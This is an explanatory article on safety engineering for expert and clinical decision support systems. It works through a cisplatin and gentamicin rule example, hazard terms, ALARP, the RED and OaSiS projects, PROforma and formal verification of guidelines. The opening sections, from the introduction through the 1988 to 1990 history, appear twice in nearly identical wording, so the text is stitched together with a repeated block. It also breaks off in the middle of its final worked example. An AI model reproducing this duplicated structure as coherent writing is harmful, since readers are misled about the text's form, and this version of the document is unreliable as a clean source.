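# Safety engineering for knowledge-based decision systems: hazard analysis, constraints, obligations and software engineering

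## What are knowledge-based decision systems, and why did they come to need safety engineering?

A knowledge-based decision system is a computer program that applies written knowledge to a particular case to recommend or take an action. Its knowledge base holds facts and rules in a form that people can read, such as which drugs harm the kidneys or what a doctor should do when a blood count falls. A separate component, the inference engine, works out what those facts and rules imply for the case. These programs descend from the expert systems of the 1970s, which researchers built to reproduce a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. According to Szolovits and Pauker's *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, the first to match human experts on bounded tasks appeared early in that decade. In medicine, they are usually called clinical decision support systems. *An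 overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) reports that hospitals now commonly run them through electronic medical records.

Safety engineering developed in industries such as aerospace, power and chemicals. Its practitioners try to work out in advance how a system could hurt someone, and then design the system to prevent it. For a long time, the field had little to do with knowledge-based systems.

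### From rules to a recommendation

Take a program that helps a cancer clinic to plan chemotherapy. Its knowledge base might contain these three rules:

- If today's plan includes cisplatin, then the patient's kidneys are at risk.
- If the patient's white cell count is low, then the patient needs an antibiotic to prevent infection.
- If the patient needs an antibiotic and the patient's kidneys are at risk, then recommend an antibiotic that does not harm the kidneys.

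A nurse enters that today's plan includes cisplatin and that the patient's white cell count is low. The inference engine compares these facts with the "if" part of each rule. The first rule matches, so the engine adds the fact that the kidneys are at risk. The second rule also matches, so it adds that the patient needs an antibiotic. The nurse's facts don't match the third rule, but the two new facts do, and the engine arrives at a recommendation. It stops when no rule can add a new fact.

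The engine contains no medical knowledge, so developers can use it to give advice on chemical plants or tax law by supplying different rules. A pharmacist who disagrees with the third rule can read it, dispute it and have it changed without anyone rewriting the program. The engine can also print the chain of rules it used as an explanation.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the program is only as good as its rules. If nobody had written the third rule, the engine would run as before and conclude that the patient needs an antibiotic, but it would not exclude antibiotics that damage the kidneys. Its reasoning would still be what logicians call sound, meaning that every conclusion follows correctly from the knowledge and the data, so the fault would lie in the missing rule.

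### Advice and action

The program can show its conclusion to a doctor or act on it, for example by sending an order to an infusion pump. Clinical systems have mostly been advisory. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of flawed systems and injured patients, describes them as tools that support clinical decisions but neither dictate them nor carry them out. The law requires clinicians to exercise independent judgement whatever the system advises. An autonomous system, by contrast, takes consequential actions without a human authorising them.

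In practice, it can be hard to tell advising from controlling. BP's chemical complex at Grangemouth in Scotland used an expert system to advise on producing butadiene more efficiently. *The Experts' Expert* (1990), a BBC television programme about expert systems, raised the question of whether such a system was advising a potentially dangerous plant or controlling it.

A knowledge-based system that only gives advice can still be dangerous, because people do not use it the way they use a reference book. J. E. Nicholls, a computer scientist at Oxford, pointed out in the *Book reviews* of the *Knowledge Engineering Review* in 1990 that designers deliberately make these systems seem natural and human, which makes their output more plausible than that of an ordinary program, even when it is wrong. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, evidently took a similar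 view of its own software. *DUST-EXPERT* (Fergus, Hoult and colleagues, 1997) describes an expert system that only offers guidance and calculations on preventing dust explosions, yet the Executive developed it to a safety integrity level, a graded standard for how dependable safety-related software must be.

### A patient on cisplatin

A medical case from Hammond, Harris and colleagues' *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* (1994) shows most of what safety engineering has to deal with. It illustrates a method and is not a guide to treatment.

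A patient's treatment plan requires cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys. Chemotherapy also suppresses the bone marrow, which lowers the white cell count and leaves the patient open to life-threatening infection. A clinician therefore wants to add an antibiotic and chooses gentamicin, which can also damage the kidneys. Hammond and colleagues advise against using antibiotics that are toxic to the kidneys during or immediately after cisplatin treatment. The general form of their rule applies when the second drug has an alternative without the same effect.

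The clinician has a good reason for wanting an antibiotic, so a program that refused all antibiotics would replace one danger with another. The timing also matters, because the same prescription might be acceptable a few weeks later. The clinician takes the dangerous step after the program has already produced a good plan.

The case also supplies examples for the basic vocabulary.

**Harm** is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A patient who loses kidney function has suffered harm.

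A **hazard** is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. If an order for gentamicin is on the patient's chart on the morning of the cisplatin infusion, there is a hazard, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

**Risk** combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A one-in-a-hundred chance of kidney failure is a greater risk than the same chance of a passing rash.

Hammond and colleagues define a system as **safety-critical** if malfunction or operator error can cause serious injury, death, environmental damage or financial disaster. A program that recommends chemotherapy drugs meets this definition. The core definition in Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* instead covers loss of life, significant property damage and environmental damage. Knight adds that many information systems are becoming safety-critical in a looser sense, because their failure can cause financial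 loss or even death.

**ALARP** ("as low as reasonably practicable") means that developers reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost far more than the benefit is worth. Automatically checking each new prescription against a list of kidney-damaging drugs costs little and is plainly worthwhile, but employing a second pharmacist to recalculate every dose by hand might not be.

The last of these, ALARP, needs some defence because it accepts that some risk will remain. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, argue that no standard can guarantee the safety of something as complex as medical software. A developer can promise only reasonable effort towards acceptable safety, and since both adjectives are vague, an organisation could keep spending indefinitely on ever smaller gains. ALARP gives it a principled place to stop, although "practicable" is still somewhat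 vague and someone has to judge what counts as too much.

Both definitions of "safety-critical" assume that something has gone wrong with the system or its operator. Knowledge-based systems do not fit this assumption well, as the example of the missing third rule showed. *Expert systems for safety-critical applications* (Fox, Hammond and colleagues, 1994) separates two problems. First, developers must protect the integrity of the knowledge base and of the programs that use it, as they would with any software. Second, they must deal with the problem the paper calls consequential safety. Advice may be unsafe even when the knowledge base has no demonstrable error and the programs operate as intended, because the knowledge of any field is incomplete and often uncertain. This second problem is the main reason ordinary quality control would not be enough.

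### The worry of 1988 to 1990

Unease about expert systems had been growing for some years before that paper. In May 1988, a one-day seminar in Copenhagen discussed their safety and risks. Jerome Ravetz, reviewing the resulting book, picked out a line that describes the difficulty well: "we want them to do perfectly things that we don't really understand".

In Britain, a working party under Margaret Boden published *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems* in 1989. It had been set up by the Council for Science and Society, a charity concerned with the social effects of technology. The report made thirteen recommendations, ranging from public education to industry standards and codes of practice. In *Book reviews* (1990), J. A. G. Hawkins noted how heavily the working party stressed autonomous systems, particularly military ones, which armed forces develop out of public view. In the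 trade press, *Expert systems present a moral maze* (Tebbutt, 1989) warned computer dealers that they would probably have to face the question of when, if ever, to let an expert system act on its own decisions. The BBC programme followed in January 1990. Its contributors included Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, in a segment on systems whose hundreds of rules might be inconsistent or incomplete.

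Members of the working party said they were "pleasantly surprised" at how few dangerous or undesirable applications they came across. Richard Thomas, another of the reviewers, accepted this on the limited knowledge of the day, but remarked that only time might tell, as it had with asbestos and high-rise flats. The concern about safety therefore came before there was much evidence of harm. I don't think that counts against it, because safety engineers are supposed to worry about accidents before they happen.

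## What are knowledge-based decision systems, and why did they come to need safety engineering?

A knowledge-based decision system is a computer program that applies written knowledge to a particular case to recommend or take an action. Its knowledge base holds facts and rules in a form that people can read, such as which drugs harm the kidneys or what a doctor should do when a blood count falls. A separate component, the inference engine, works out what those facts and rules imply for the case. These programs descend from the expert systems of the 1970s, which researchers built to reproduce a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, write that the first systems to match human experts on bounded tasks appeared in the early 1970s. In medicine, such programs are usually called clinical decision support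 systems, and Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, report that hospitals now commonly run them through electronic medical records.

Safety engineering developed in other industries, such as aerospace and power. Its practitioners try to work out in advance how a system could hurt someone, and then design the system to prevent that harm.

### From rules to a recommendation

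Take a program that helps a cancer clinic to plan chemotherapy. Its knowledge base might contain these rules:

- If today's plan includes cisplatin, then the patient's kidneys are at risk.
- If the patient's white cell count is low, then the patient needs an antibiotic to prevent infection.
- If the patient needs an antibiotic and the patient's kidneys are at risk, then recommend an antibiotic that does not harm the kidneys.

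A nurse enters two facts, that today's plan includes cisplatin and that the white cell count is low. The inference engine compares these facts with the "if" part of each rule. The first rule matches, so the engine adds the fact that the kidneys are at risk. The second rule also matches, so the engine adds that the patient needs an antibiotic. These two new facts trigger the third rule, which the nurse's facts alone would not have triggered, and the engine makes a recommendation. It stops when no rule can add a new fact.

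The engine contains no medical knowledge, so developers can give it different rules and use it for advice on chemical plants or tax law. A pharmacist who reads the third rule and disagrees with it can have it changed without anyone rewriting the program. The engine can also print the chain of rules behind its advice as an explanation.

A program built this way is only as good as its rules. If nobody had thought to write the third rule, the engine would still conclude that the patient needs an antibiotic, but it would not exclude antibiotics that damage the kidneys. Its reasoning would still be sound, meaning that every conclusion follows correctly from the knowledge and the data, but the knowledge would be incomplete.

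### Advice and action

The program can show its conclusion to a doctor or act on that conclusion itself, for example by sending an order to an infusion pump. Clinical systems are designed to advise. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of flawed systems and injured patients, describes them as tools that support clinical decisions but neither dictate them nor carry them out. The law requires the clinician to exercise independent judgement whatever the system displays. An autonomous system, by contrast, takes consequential actions directly, without a human authorising them.

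In practice, the line between advising and controlling can be hard to draw. BP's chemical complex at Grangemouth in Scotland used an expert system to advise on producing butadiene more efficiently. *The Experts' Expert*, a 1990 BBC television programme about the technology, asked whether such a system was advising a potentially dangerous plant or controlling it.

A knowledge-based system that only gives advice may still be dangerous, because people might not read its advice as they would a reference book. J. E. Nicholls, a computer scientist at Oxford, pointed out in the *Book reviews* of the *Knowledge Engineering Review* in 1990 that designers deliberately make these systems seem natural and human, which makes their output more plausible than that of an ordinary program, even when it is wrong. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, developed one of its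 own advisory systems to a safety integrity level, a graded standard for how dependable safety-related software must be. *DUST-EXPERT* (Fergus, Hoult and colleagues, 1997) describes this expert system, which offers guidance and calculations on preventing dust explosions.

### A patient on cisplatin

*Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* (Hammond, Harris and colleagues, 1994) presents a medical case that includes most of the problems safety engineers face with knowledge-based decision systems. The case illustrates a method and is not a guide to treatment.

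A patient is due to receive cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that is a necessary part of the treatment plan but can damage the kidneys. Chemotherapy also suppresses the bone marrow, which lowers the white cell count and exposes the patient to life-threatening infection. A clinician therefore wants to add an antibiotic and chooses gentamicin, which can also damage the kidneys. Hammond and colleagues advise avoiding kidney-toxic antibiotics during cisplatin treatment and immediately afterwards. Their general rule applies when the second drug has an alternative without the same effect.

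The clinician has a good reason for wanting an antibiotic, so a program that refused all antibiotics would replace one danger with another. The precaution also applies only during the treatment and just after it. The clinician takes the dangerous step after the program has already produced a good plan.

*Harm* is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. For the same patient, losing kidney function would be a harm. A *hazard* is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. An order for gentamicin on the patient's chart on the morning of the cisplatin infusion is a hazard, even though it has not hurt anyone yet. *Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of kidney failure is a greater risk than the same chance of a passing rash.

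Hammond and colleagues call a system *safety-critical* if malfunction or operator error causes serious injury, death, environmental damage or financial disaster. A program that recommends chemotherapy drugs meets that description. Definitions vary slightly. Knight, in *Safety Critical Systems*, names loss of life, significant property damage and environmental damage, and adds that many information systems are becoming safety-critical in a more general sense, because their failure can lead to financial loss or even death.

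Under the principle of *ALARP*, or "as low as reasonably practicable", developers reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost far more than it gains. Automatically checking each new prescription against a list of kidney-damaging drugs costs little and is plainly worth doing, but employing a second pharmacist to recalculate every dose by hand might not be. The principle needs some defence because it allows some risk to remain. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, argue that no current standard can guarantee the safety of something as complex as medical software. The most a developer can promise is reasonable effort towards acceptable safety. Because "reasonable" and "acceptable" are both vague, an organisation could keep spending indefinitely on smaller and smaller gains. ALARP gives it a principled place to stop, although someone still has to judge what is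 practicable.

Both definitions of "safety-critical" depend on something going wrong with the system or its operator. Knowledge-based systems don't fit these definitions well, as the missing third rule showed. In *Expert systems for safety-critical applications*, Fox, Hammond and colleagues (1994) accept that developers must protect the integrity of the knowledge base and the programs that use it, as they would with any software. But they add a problem they call "consequential safety": the advice may be unsafe even when the knowledge base has no demonstrable error and the programs operate as intended, because knowledge of any field is incomplete and often uncertain.

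### The worry of 1988 to 1990

Unease about expert systems had been building for some years before that paper. A one-day seminar in Copenhagen in May 1988 was devoted to their safety and risks. Jerome Ravetz, reviewing the resulting book, quoted a line that describes the difficulty well: "we want them to do perfectly things that we don't really understand".

In Britain, a working party under Margaret Boden published *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems* in 1989 for the Council for Science and Society, a charity concerned with the social effects of technology. It made thirteen recommendations, on matters ranging from education to industry standards and codes of practice. J. A. G. Hawkins, one of three reviewers of the report in *Book reviews* (1990), noted its heavy emphasis on the dangers of autonomous systems, particularly military ones, which secrecy shields from public scrutiny.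 Tebbutt (1989) warned computer dealers in a trade press article, *Expert systems present a moral maze*, that they would probably face such issues themselves, including when, if ever, to let an expert system act on its own decisions. The BBC programme followed in January 1990 and included Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, in a segment on systems whose hundreds of rules might be inconsistent or incomplete.

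The working party's members said they were "pleasantly surprised" at how few dangerous or undesirable applications they found. Richard Thomas, another of the reviewers, thought this reaction justified given how little was known at the time, but added that perhaps only time would tell, as with asbestos and high-rise flats. The concern therefore ran ahead of the evidence, which is reasonable because a safety engineer's job is to anticipate accidents.

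### Fox's two demands

John Fox, who trained as an experimental psychologist and worked on medical AI at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, appeared in the BBC programme. In his editorial *Safe expert systems*, Fox (1990) argued that AI researchers had put great effort into how a machine draws conclusions and too little into how it should decide. A decision maker also has to weigh the costs and benefits of possible actions, judge how much information is enough to choose safely, and know what to do when new information casts doubt on the choice.

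Classical decision theory already covered part of this. It tells an agent to pick the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Fox wanted AI researchers to learn the theory, but thought it too inflexible for unexpected events. It offers little help with recognising that a decision is needed or with drawing up the options. In the cisplatin case, a program could use it to compare gentamicin with another antibiotic, but only after identifying the choice of antibiotic as a decision that affects the kidneys.

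Fox therefore asked for good performance in a broad sense. The system must decide well even on poor data, work out which decision the situation calls for, and change its goals as circumstances change. He also asked for what he called responsibility, which means that people must be able to find out why a decision led to an error, and that a skilled supervisor must be able to take overriding control where practical. To make this possible, people must be able to inspect the options, data, assumptions and conclusions behind each decision, along with the goals and methods of the decision process.

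In the same issue of the journal, Nicholls doubted that inspection would help much. He thought that few users could evaluate a printed chain of reasoning, and that seeing one would merely strengthen their belief that the system was right. Fox's wording partly meets this objection, because he had supervisors and auditors in mind as well as everyday users. A pharmacist who has time to study a set of rules may well find a flaw that a tired doctor on a ward would miss.

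The clinician who adds gentamicin is overriding the program's plan. Allowing overrides protects the patient from the program's mistakes but exposes the patient to the clinician's, so a safe system also has to check the changes people make to its recommendations.

### RED, OaSiS and *Safe and Sound*

The British government took an interest in the safety of computer-controlled systems at a good time for Fox. Hansard's *safety critical software* (1990) records that an interdepartmental committee launched "SafeIT", a consultation on the subject, on 8 June 1990. By February 1991, the Department of Trade and Industry had put up £9 million and the Science and Engineering Research Council £3 million for research on safety-critical systems, according to *Contemporary Systems and Cybernetics* (1991). Applicants had to collaborate to qualify.

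One project this programme funded was RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions), which Tech Monitor described as a three-year, £1.3 million effort. The Imperial Cancer Research Fund contributed its theories of decision-making and built an application for managing cancer patients. Queen Mary and Westfield College studied how to represent general safety concepts, such as "fail-safe", inside a program. Lloyd's Register, known mainly for inspecting ships, worked on an application for assessing the safety of ships and nuclear power stations. Integral Solutions, a software company, hoped eventually to license the tools. Masons, a firm of solicitors, examined who would be liable if a system's advice caused damage.

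In the project, Fox and colleagues aimed to identify general rules for reasoning about safety, define a decision procedure that explicitly applies those rules, and adapt mathematical methods of software verification to knowledge bases. Fox's ambition went beyond medicine. In *John Fox on AI safety*, a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, he recalled wanting a general design for autonomous agents that people could trust as much as competent humans on comparable tasks, though commercial suppliers later showed less interest than he had hoped.

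The cancer application was OaSiS. Oncologists often do not know the best treatment for a cancer, so they enter patients in clinical trials. Each trial follows a protocol, a detailed plan of therapy, and a clinic might use as many as 40 protocols of 30 to 50 pages each. OaSiS was a shell, meaning it could work with any protocol its users could express in a suitable form. It computed the treatment the protocol called for, and the clinician could then modify this recommendation. The developers intended the program to vet the modification, and the gentamicin problem arises at this step.

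Chemotherapy was a demanding test because the margin between a dose that works against the tumour and one that threatens the patient's life is usually narrow. Hammond and colleagues also mention fatal accidents in which staff gave drugs by the wrong route. Before implementing OaSiS, they studied many written protocols and talked to clinical and pharmacy staff. They derived generic safety rules from this work, using variables so that one rule could cover many drugs, and began experimenting with a logic that could express obligations. They left out computer-controlled equipment such as radiotherapy machines. OaSiS had not begun even a preliminary field evaluation when they wrote, so their paper is evidence that the analysis could be done, but not that patients fared better.

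Lucas (1995), working independently in Utrecht, saw the same need. *Logic engineering in medicine* argued that medical systems needed reliable engineering principles because they were safety-critical, and that logic could supply the foundation. A later European project, with a London coordinator according to the European Union's research database CORDIS, set out to combine the safety techniques with an established method for building knowledge-based systems, again for cancer protocols.

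Fox and Subrata Das, who had worked on the logic in RED, described their approach in *Safe and Sound* (2000), which combines conventional software engineering with a systematic method for building intelligent agents. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote the foreword. Much of the book concerns PROforma, a logic-based language for specifying decisions and plans of care. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, Fox (2001) gave practical reasons for using logic. The developers worked in a cancer research institute, where clinicians would use the software on real patients, and they wanted design tools with strong enough formal foundations to offer some guarantee of quality.

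### Four kinds of protection

By 2003, Fox and Thomson had sorted the published approaches to quality and safety in clinical systems into four groups. Each group addresses a different way the cisplatin patient might be harmed.

1. Rigorous software engineering makes the underlying platform reliable. It should catch a fault that causes the program to lose a blood result or misread a date.
2. Systematic quality control covers the medical content and the evidence behind it. A reviewer might notice that nobody had entered gentamicin among the drugs that damage kidneys.
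3. Explicit hazard management continues while the system is running. It matters when the clinician adds gentamicin to a plan that was safe without it.
4. Comprehensive documentation allows users, licensees and others to review quality and safety. A hospital pharmacist who has never met the developers can find out which drug combinations they considered.

Fox and Thomson did not report a trial of the four together, and they advised against applying them all to every project. The most rigorous software methods need scarce skills and raise costs, which could discourage companies from making useful clinical products. They proposed starting each project with a short hazard study and matching the strictness of all later work to the risk found. Their tentative scale has four levels. The lowest is for software whose use or misuse has no identifiable consequence for illness or death. Their example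 of the highest is a system that could recommend a drug the patient should not have.

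## What does ordinary software engineering contribute, and why is a correct system not always a safe one?

A team that builds the chemotherapy program has to engineer both the software platform (the inference engine, screens, patient database and links to other hospital systems) and the knowledge base that the platform uses. A fault in either could put gentamicin on the cisplatin patient's chart, but only someone who knows the medicine will notice that a rule about kidney damage is out of date.

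### Engineering the platform

The platform is ordinary software, and developers can maintain it with ordinary methods. They start from a specification, a written statement of what the program must do, such as "before recommending a drug, the program must load the patient's latest blood count". Testers then check the program against each requirement. A version control system stores every earlier version of the code and records who changed what. When someone finds a fault, the team can work out when it entered the program and which clinics are running the faulty version.

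Fox and Thomson also ask for a written quality plan that covers implementation, testing and maintenance, and for a record of every test and its result, so that others can review them. An independent person should sign off the software and its documentation as fit for purpose before the developers release it to anyone else.

Many teams obtain the inference engine as part of a ready-made package, called a shell, and assume that the supplier has tested it. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, warn that this assumption can be wrong, particularly with a new version, and that critical applications need separate tests of the engine. The same rules can be safe on one engine and dangerous on another, because engines can differ in how they choose when several rules match at once. Suppose one rule recommends gentamicin to any patient who needs an antibiotic, and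 another recommends a kidney-safe antibiotic to patients who need one and are on cisplatin. An engine that prefers the more specific rule will recommend the kidney-safe antibiotic to a patient on cisplatin, but one that applies whichever rule comes first in the file might recommend gentamicin.

### Engineering the knowledge

Fox and Thomson apply the same quality plan, test records and sign-off to the medical content. They add that competent reviewers should both read the rules and run the program on standard cases, because a rule that reads well may combine badly with others. Users should be able to see the content in legible form and report problems easily. The content should get at least the quality assurance that medical journals and reference books get.

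Medical content also goes out of date in a way that code does not, because research often shows that an established treatment is ineffective or even hazardous. Every rule based on the old evidence then has to be reviewed. It helps if each rule is stored with its source, the date of its last review and the reviewer's name. When a new trial changes the advice on a drug, the team can find the affected rules, rewrite them and rerun the standard cases. With version control, the team can also identify which patients received advice from the old rules.

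O'Keefe and O'Leary also doubt that the expert who supplied a system's rules can validate it by declaring that it performs at the expert's own level. They grant that such a declaration is convenient for legal liability. They are equally wary of claims that a system is "90% correct", because the figure depends on the test cases. They note that roughly 95 to 98 per cent of American firms do not go bankrupt in a typical year. A program that predicted survival for every firm would score about 95 per cent or more and miss every bankruptcy. A chemotherapy program could score similarly on routine patients if few of them needed an antibiotic during cisplatin treatment.

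These practices serve two purposes, which software engineers call verification and validation. Verification means "building the system right" and validation means "building the right system", in the phrases that O'Keefe and O'Leary repeat. Verification is much easier to automate.

### Checking the rules against each other

Running a program on sample patients will reveal some of the errors in its knowledge base. But even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee that none remain, according to Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982). *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* describes their program for examining the rules directly, before there is a working system to test. They wrote it for ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised doctors on experimental chemotherapy protocols. Other groups extended the idea, and *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based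 systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) compares five such tools.

The following rule set contains one example of each fault that these tools look for.

1. If the white cell count is low, then the patient needs an antibiotic.
2. If the white cell count is low and the patient has a fever, then the patient needs an antibiotic.
3. If the patient needs an antibiotic, then recommend gentamicin.
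4. If the white cell count is low, then recommend gentamicin.
5. If today's plan includes cisplatin, then do not recommend gentamicin.
6. If the recommendation is gentamicin, then the patient needs an antibiotic.

**Circularity** is a chain of rules that leads back to its starting point. Rule 3 goes from needing an antibiotic to gentamicin, and rule 6 goes from gentamicin back to needing an antibiotic. This loop is harmless in an engine that works forward from the facts and stops when it can add nothing new, but an engine that works backward from a question could go round it indefinitely, because each of the two conclusions depends on the other. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed that tests for such loops. The developers delete rule 6 to break the loop. It makes sense to remove loops first,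 because KB-Reducer, one of the later tools, cannot look for redundancy or contradiction while a loop remains.

**Subsumption** means that two rules reach the same conclusion but one has extra conditions. Rule 2 adds a fever to the condition of rule 1, so rule 1 applies whenever rule 2 does, and rule 2 is redundant. Preece and colleagues caution that these findings are symptoms of probable errors and that the real error may lie elsewhere, so deleting rule 2 could be the wrong repair. Perhaps the oncologist wanted antibiotics only for patients who have both a low count and a fever, in which case rule 1 is the mistake and the developers would be deleting the correct rule. Suppose they ask, and the oncologist confirms rule 1.

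A rule is **redundant**, in the general sense, if the other rules already imply it. Rule 4 recommends gentamicin directly from a low white cell count, but rules 1 and 3 together reach the same recommendation in two steps. EVA, another Lockheed tool, detects this by removing a rule, assuming its conditions and trying to prove its conclusion from the other rules. The ONCOCIN program would miss this case because it doesn't follow chains of rules. Redundancy does no damage until someone edits the knowledge base. If a pharmacist later replaces gentamicin in rule 3 but overlooks rule 4, the program will still recommend gentamicin, so the developers delete rule 4.

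**Contradiction** arises when the rules support incompatible conclusions about the same patient. If the patient has a low white cell count and is receiving cisplatin today, rules 1 and 3 together recommend gentamicin and rule 5 forbids it. Suwa and colleagues consider only this type of inconsistency certain to be an error.

**Gaps** are situations in which the program should reach a conclusion but no rule supplies one. To find them, the ONCOCIN program lists every combination of the facts that the rules use. Three rules are left, and they use two facts that a nurse can enter, so there are four combinations:

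| White cell count | Cisplatin today | What the rules conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Recommend gentamicin |
| Low | Yes | Recommend gentamicin, and do not recommend it (contradiction) |
| Not low | Yes | Do not recommend gentamicin |
| Not low | No | Nothing (gap) |

The oncologist and the developers then agree on a repaired set:

- If the white cell count is low, then the patient needs an antibiotic.
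- If the white cell count is not low, then recommend no preventive antibiotic.
- If the patient needs an antibiotic and today's plan does not include cisplatin, then recommend gentamicin.
- If the patient needs an antibiotic and today's plan includes cisplatin, then recommend an antibiotic that does not harm the kidneys.

Every combination now leads to exactly one recommendation.

Suwa and colleagues applied the same procedure to ONCOCIN's rules for the dose of cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug. The dose depended on whether the patient's blood counts called for a reduction, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation. Among the eight combinations, the program found one redundancy, one contradiction and two gaps. In the contradiction, one rule lowered the dose because of the blood counts and another did not. Both gaps concerned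 patients whose counts called for a lower dose and who had not just had radiation. The program found these errors, which could hurt patients, without any knowledge of oncology, but an oncologist still had to judge each finding. The program once proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense, and in the discussion that followed, the team realized that several yes-or-no facts were really different values of a single fact.

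The number of combinations to check for gaps grows rapidly with the number of facts. If the rules use *p* facts, each with *v* possible values, there are *v* to the power *p* combinations. Preece and colleagues describe a knowledge base of only 144 rules that used 49 facts with three values each, which gives 3⁴⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²³ combinations. Their tool, COVER, generated about 11,000. It combined only facts that the existing rules connect, and it began with the smallest combinations so that once it found a gap, it could skip every larger combination containing it. However, COVER does not look for gaps between facts that no rule has yet connected, such as an overlooked drug interaction.

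### PROforma and the value of a defined meaning

The rules above are in English, which makes them imprecise. "Today's plan includes cisplatin" could mean that the patient receives the drug today or that it belongs to the current cycle of treatment, and "low" doesn't specify a number. Writing the rules in a formal language requires the author to settle such points. Its syntax determines what the author may write, and its semantics determines what each expression means and what the computer does with it. Lucas adds that developers using a logical language know in advance that every conclusion follows from the represented knowledge and that the program will miss no relevant conclusion.

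PROforma, the language that Fox's group developed for decisions and plans of care, has a precise syntax and semantics. An author builds a guideline from four types of task:

- An *enquiry* asks someone for data. In the cisplatin case, it would ask the nurse for the white cell count and today's drugs.
- A *decision* is a choice between candidates, such as gentamicin, a kidney-safe antibiotic and no antibiotic. Each candidate has arguments attached to it, which are logical conditions that affect the recommendation when they are true.
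- An *action* asks someone outside the program to do something, such as prescribe the drug.
- A *plan* groups other tasks, including smaller plans.

The author can require one task to finish before another begins, and can give each task preconditions. Here, the decision would begin only after the enquiry finished, and the action only after the decision. During a patient's treatment, the PROforma engine tracks which tasks are complete and which remain.

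*Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (Sutton, Taylor and Earle, 2006) reports how the language performed in a working project. The team built a web-based system for patients with high blood pressure, using a version of the British Hypertension Society's guideline. Pharmacists at six community pharmacies would measure patients' blood pressure, and the system would advise them when each patient should return. If a patient needed different medication, the system would send its advice to a doctor, who could change the prescription. The team planned to invite 250 patients at first.

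PROforma could express the clinical reasoning the guideline required, and its arguments served as natural explanations of the advice for users. But the team encountered several limits.

Its system could advise urgent referral or a return visit in two, four or eight weeks, and the software that displayed the advice assumed that only one option would be active at a time. PROforma could not express, check or enforce that condition. If a mistake in the logic had triggered both an urgent referral and a return in eight weeks, the language would not have prevented it.

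Authors also had to copy an argument whenever it applied to more than one candidate. In the cisplatin case, "the patient is receiving cisplatin" counts against gentamicin and in favour of the alternative, so it would appear twice. This redundancy is again dangerous, because an author who later corrected one copy could forget the other.

PROforma also had no complete way of drawing a guideline on paper, so when the team needed diagrams to discuss with clinicians, it drew them in UML, a general software notation, and then translated them into PROforma. The translation made it harder to give usable explanations, because the decisions in the program no longer matched the choice points in the diagrams. Finally, authors could not hide a guideline's inner details from the rest of the software, so it was hard to know whether a change to the medical logic would break something elsewhere.

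The evidence for these findings is thin. It consists mainly of Sutton's comments as the developer, which he and his colleagues discussed until they agreed. Sutton was also one of the principal designers of the PROforma software they used, which is a reason to discount the praise somewhat, but hardly the complaints, since he had no obvious motive to exaggerate them. The evaluation concerns the language and did not measure whether patients did better.

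### Proving things about guidelines

Once a guideline is written in a language with a defined meaning, researchers can try to prove things about it. The European project Protocure tested whether this was practical. *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006) describes the test, which used an American guideline on jaundice in newborn babies and a Dutch one on type 2 diabetes. Both had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Dutch general practitioners used the diabetes guideline daily, so any faults would be ones that expert review had missed.

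The team first rewrote each guideline in Asbru, a language for medical plans. The ten-page jaundice guideline became about 40 plans. The team then translated the Asbru version into the logic of KIV, a program that helps people construct mathematical proofs. It also wrote down properties that a good guideline should have and tried to prove that the two guidelines had them. The team was looking for ambiguity, incompleteness and inconsistency. A panel of medical experts judged that the problems it found were serious and should be avoided. The project set a modest test of success, which was to find one serious error or several trivial ones. The results therefore showed that the method can work on good guidelines, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would be worthwhile.

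Proofs in KIV take skilled human effort. Bäumler, Balser and colleagues (2006), in *Verification of Medical Guidelines by Model Checking*, tried a more automatic method on the jaundice guideline. A model checker explores every state that a simplified version of a system can reach and looks for one that violates a given property. Bäumler and colleagues let the bilirubin level (the measure of jaundice) and other readings change arbitrarily, rather than predicting how a baby would respond to treatment, to check whether the guideline reacted adequately in every possible case. To keep the model small, they left out time, which their chosen properties did not involve. Finding a fault in timing, such as giving gentamicin too soon after cisplatin, would need a different tool.

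A check of this kind can fail even when the medical process is sound. Osterweil and Henneman describe a similar analysis of a real blood transfusion process. It found defects in the process, which led to improvements, but the method also reveals errors in the formal description and in the properties being checked.

### Sound but unsafe

In 1993, Fox argued that logic programming and software engineering together offer a powerful way to make medical software sound, but that for people to trust it, developers must also show, as far as possible, that it is safe. Sound reasoning does not guarantee safety, which depends on what happens to the patient when someone acts on the conclusions.

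The worked example shows how far apart the two can be. The original rules contradicted each other because one recommended gentamicin to every patient who needed an antibiotic and another forbade it with cisplatin. A checking tool can report the clash but cannot tell which rule is wrong. Suppose that a developer with no medical training deletes the rule about cisplatin and then fills the gap. The knowledge base now reads:

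- If the white cell count is low, then the patient needs an antibiotic.
- If the patient needs an antibiotic, then recommend gentamicin.
- If the white cell count is not low, then recommend no preventive antibiotic.

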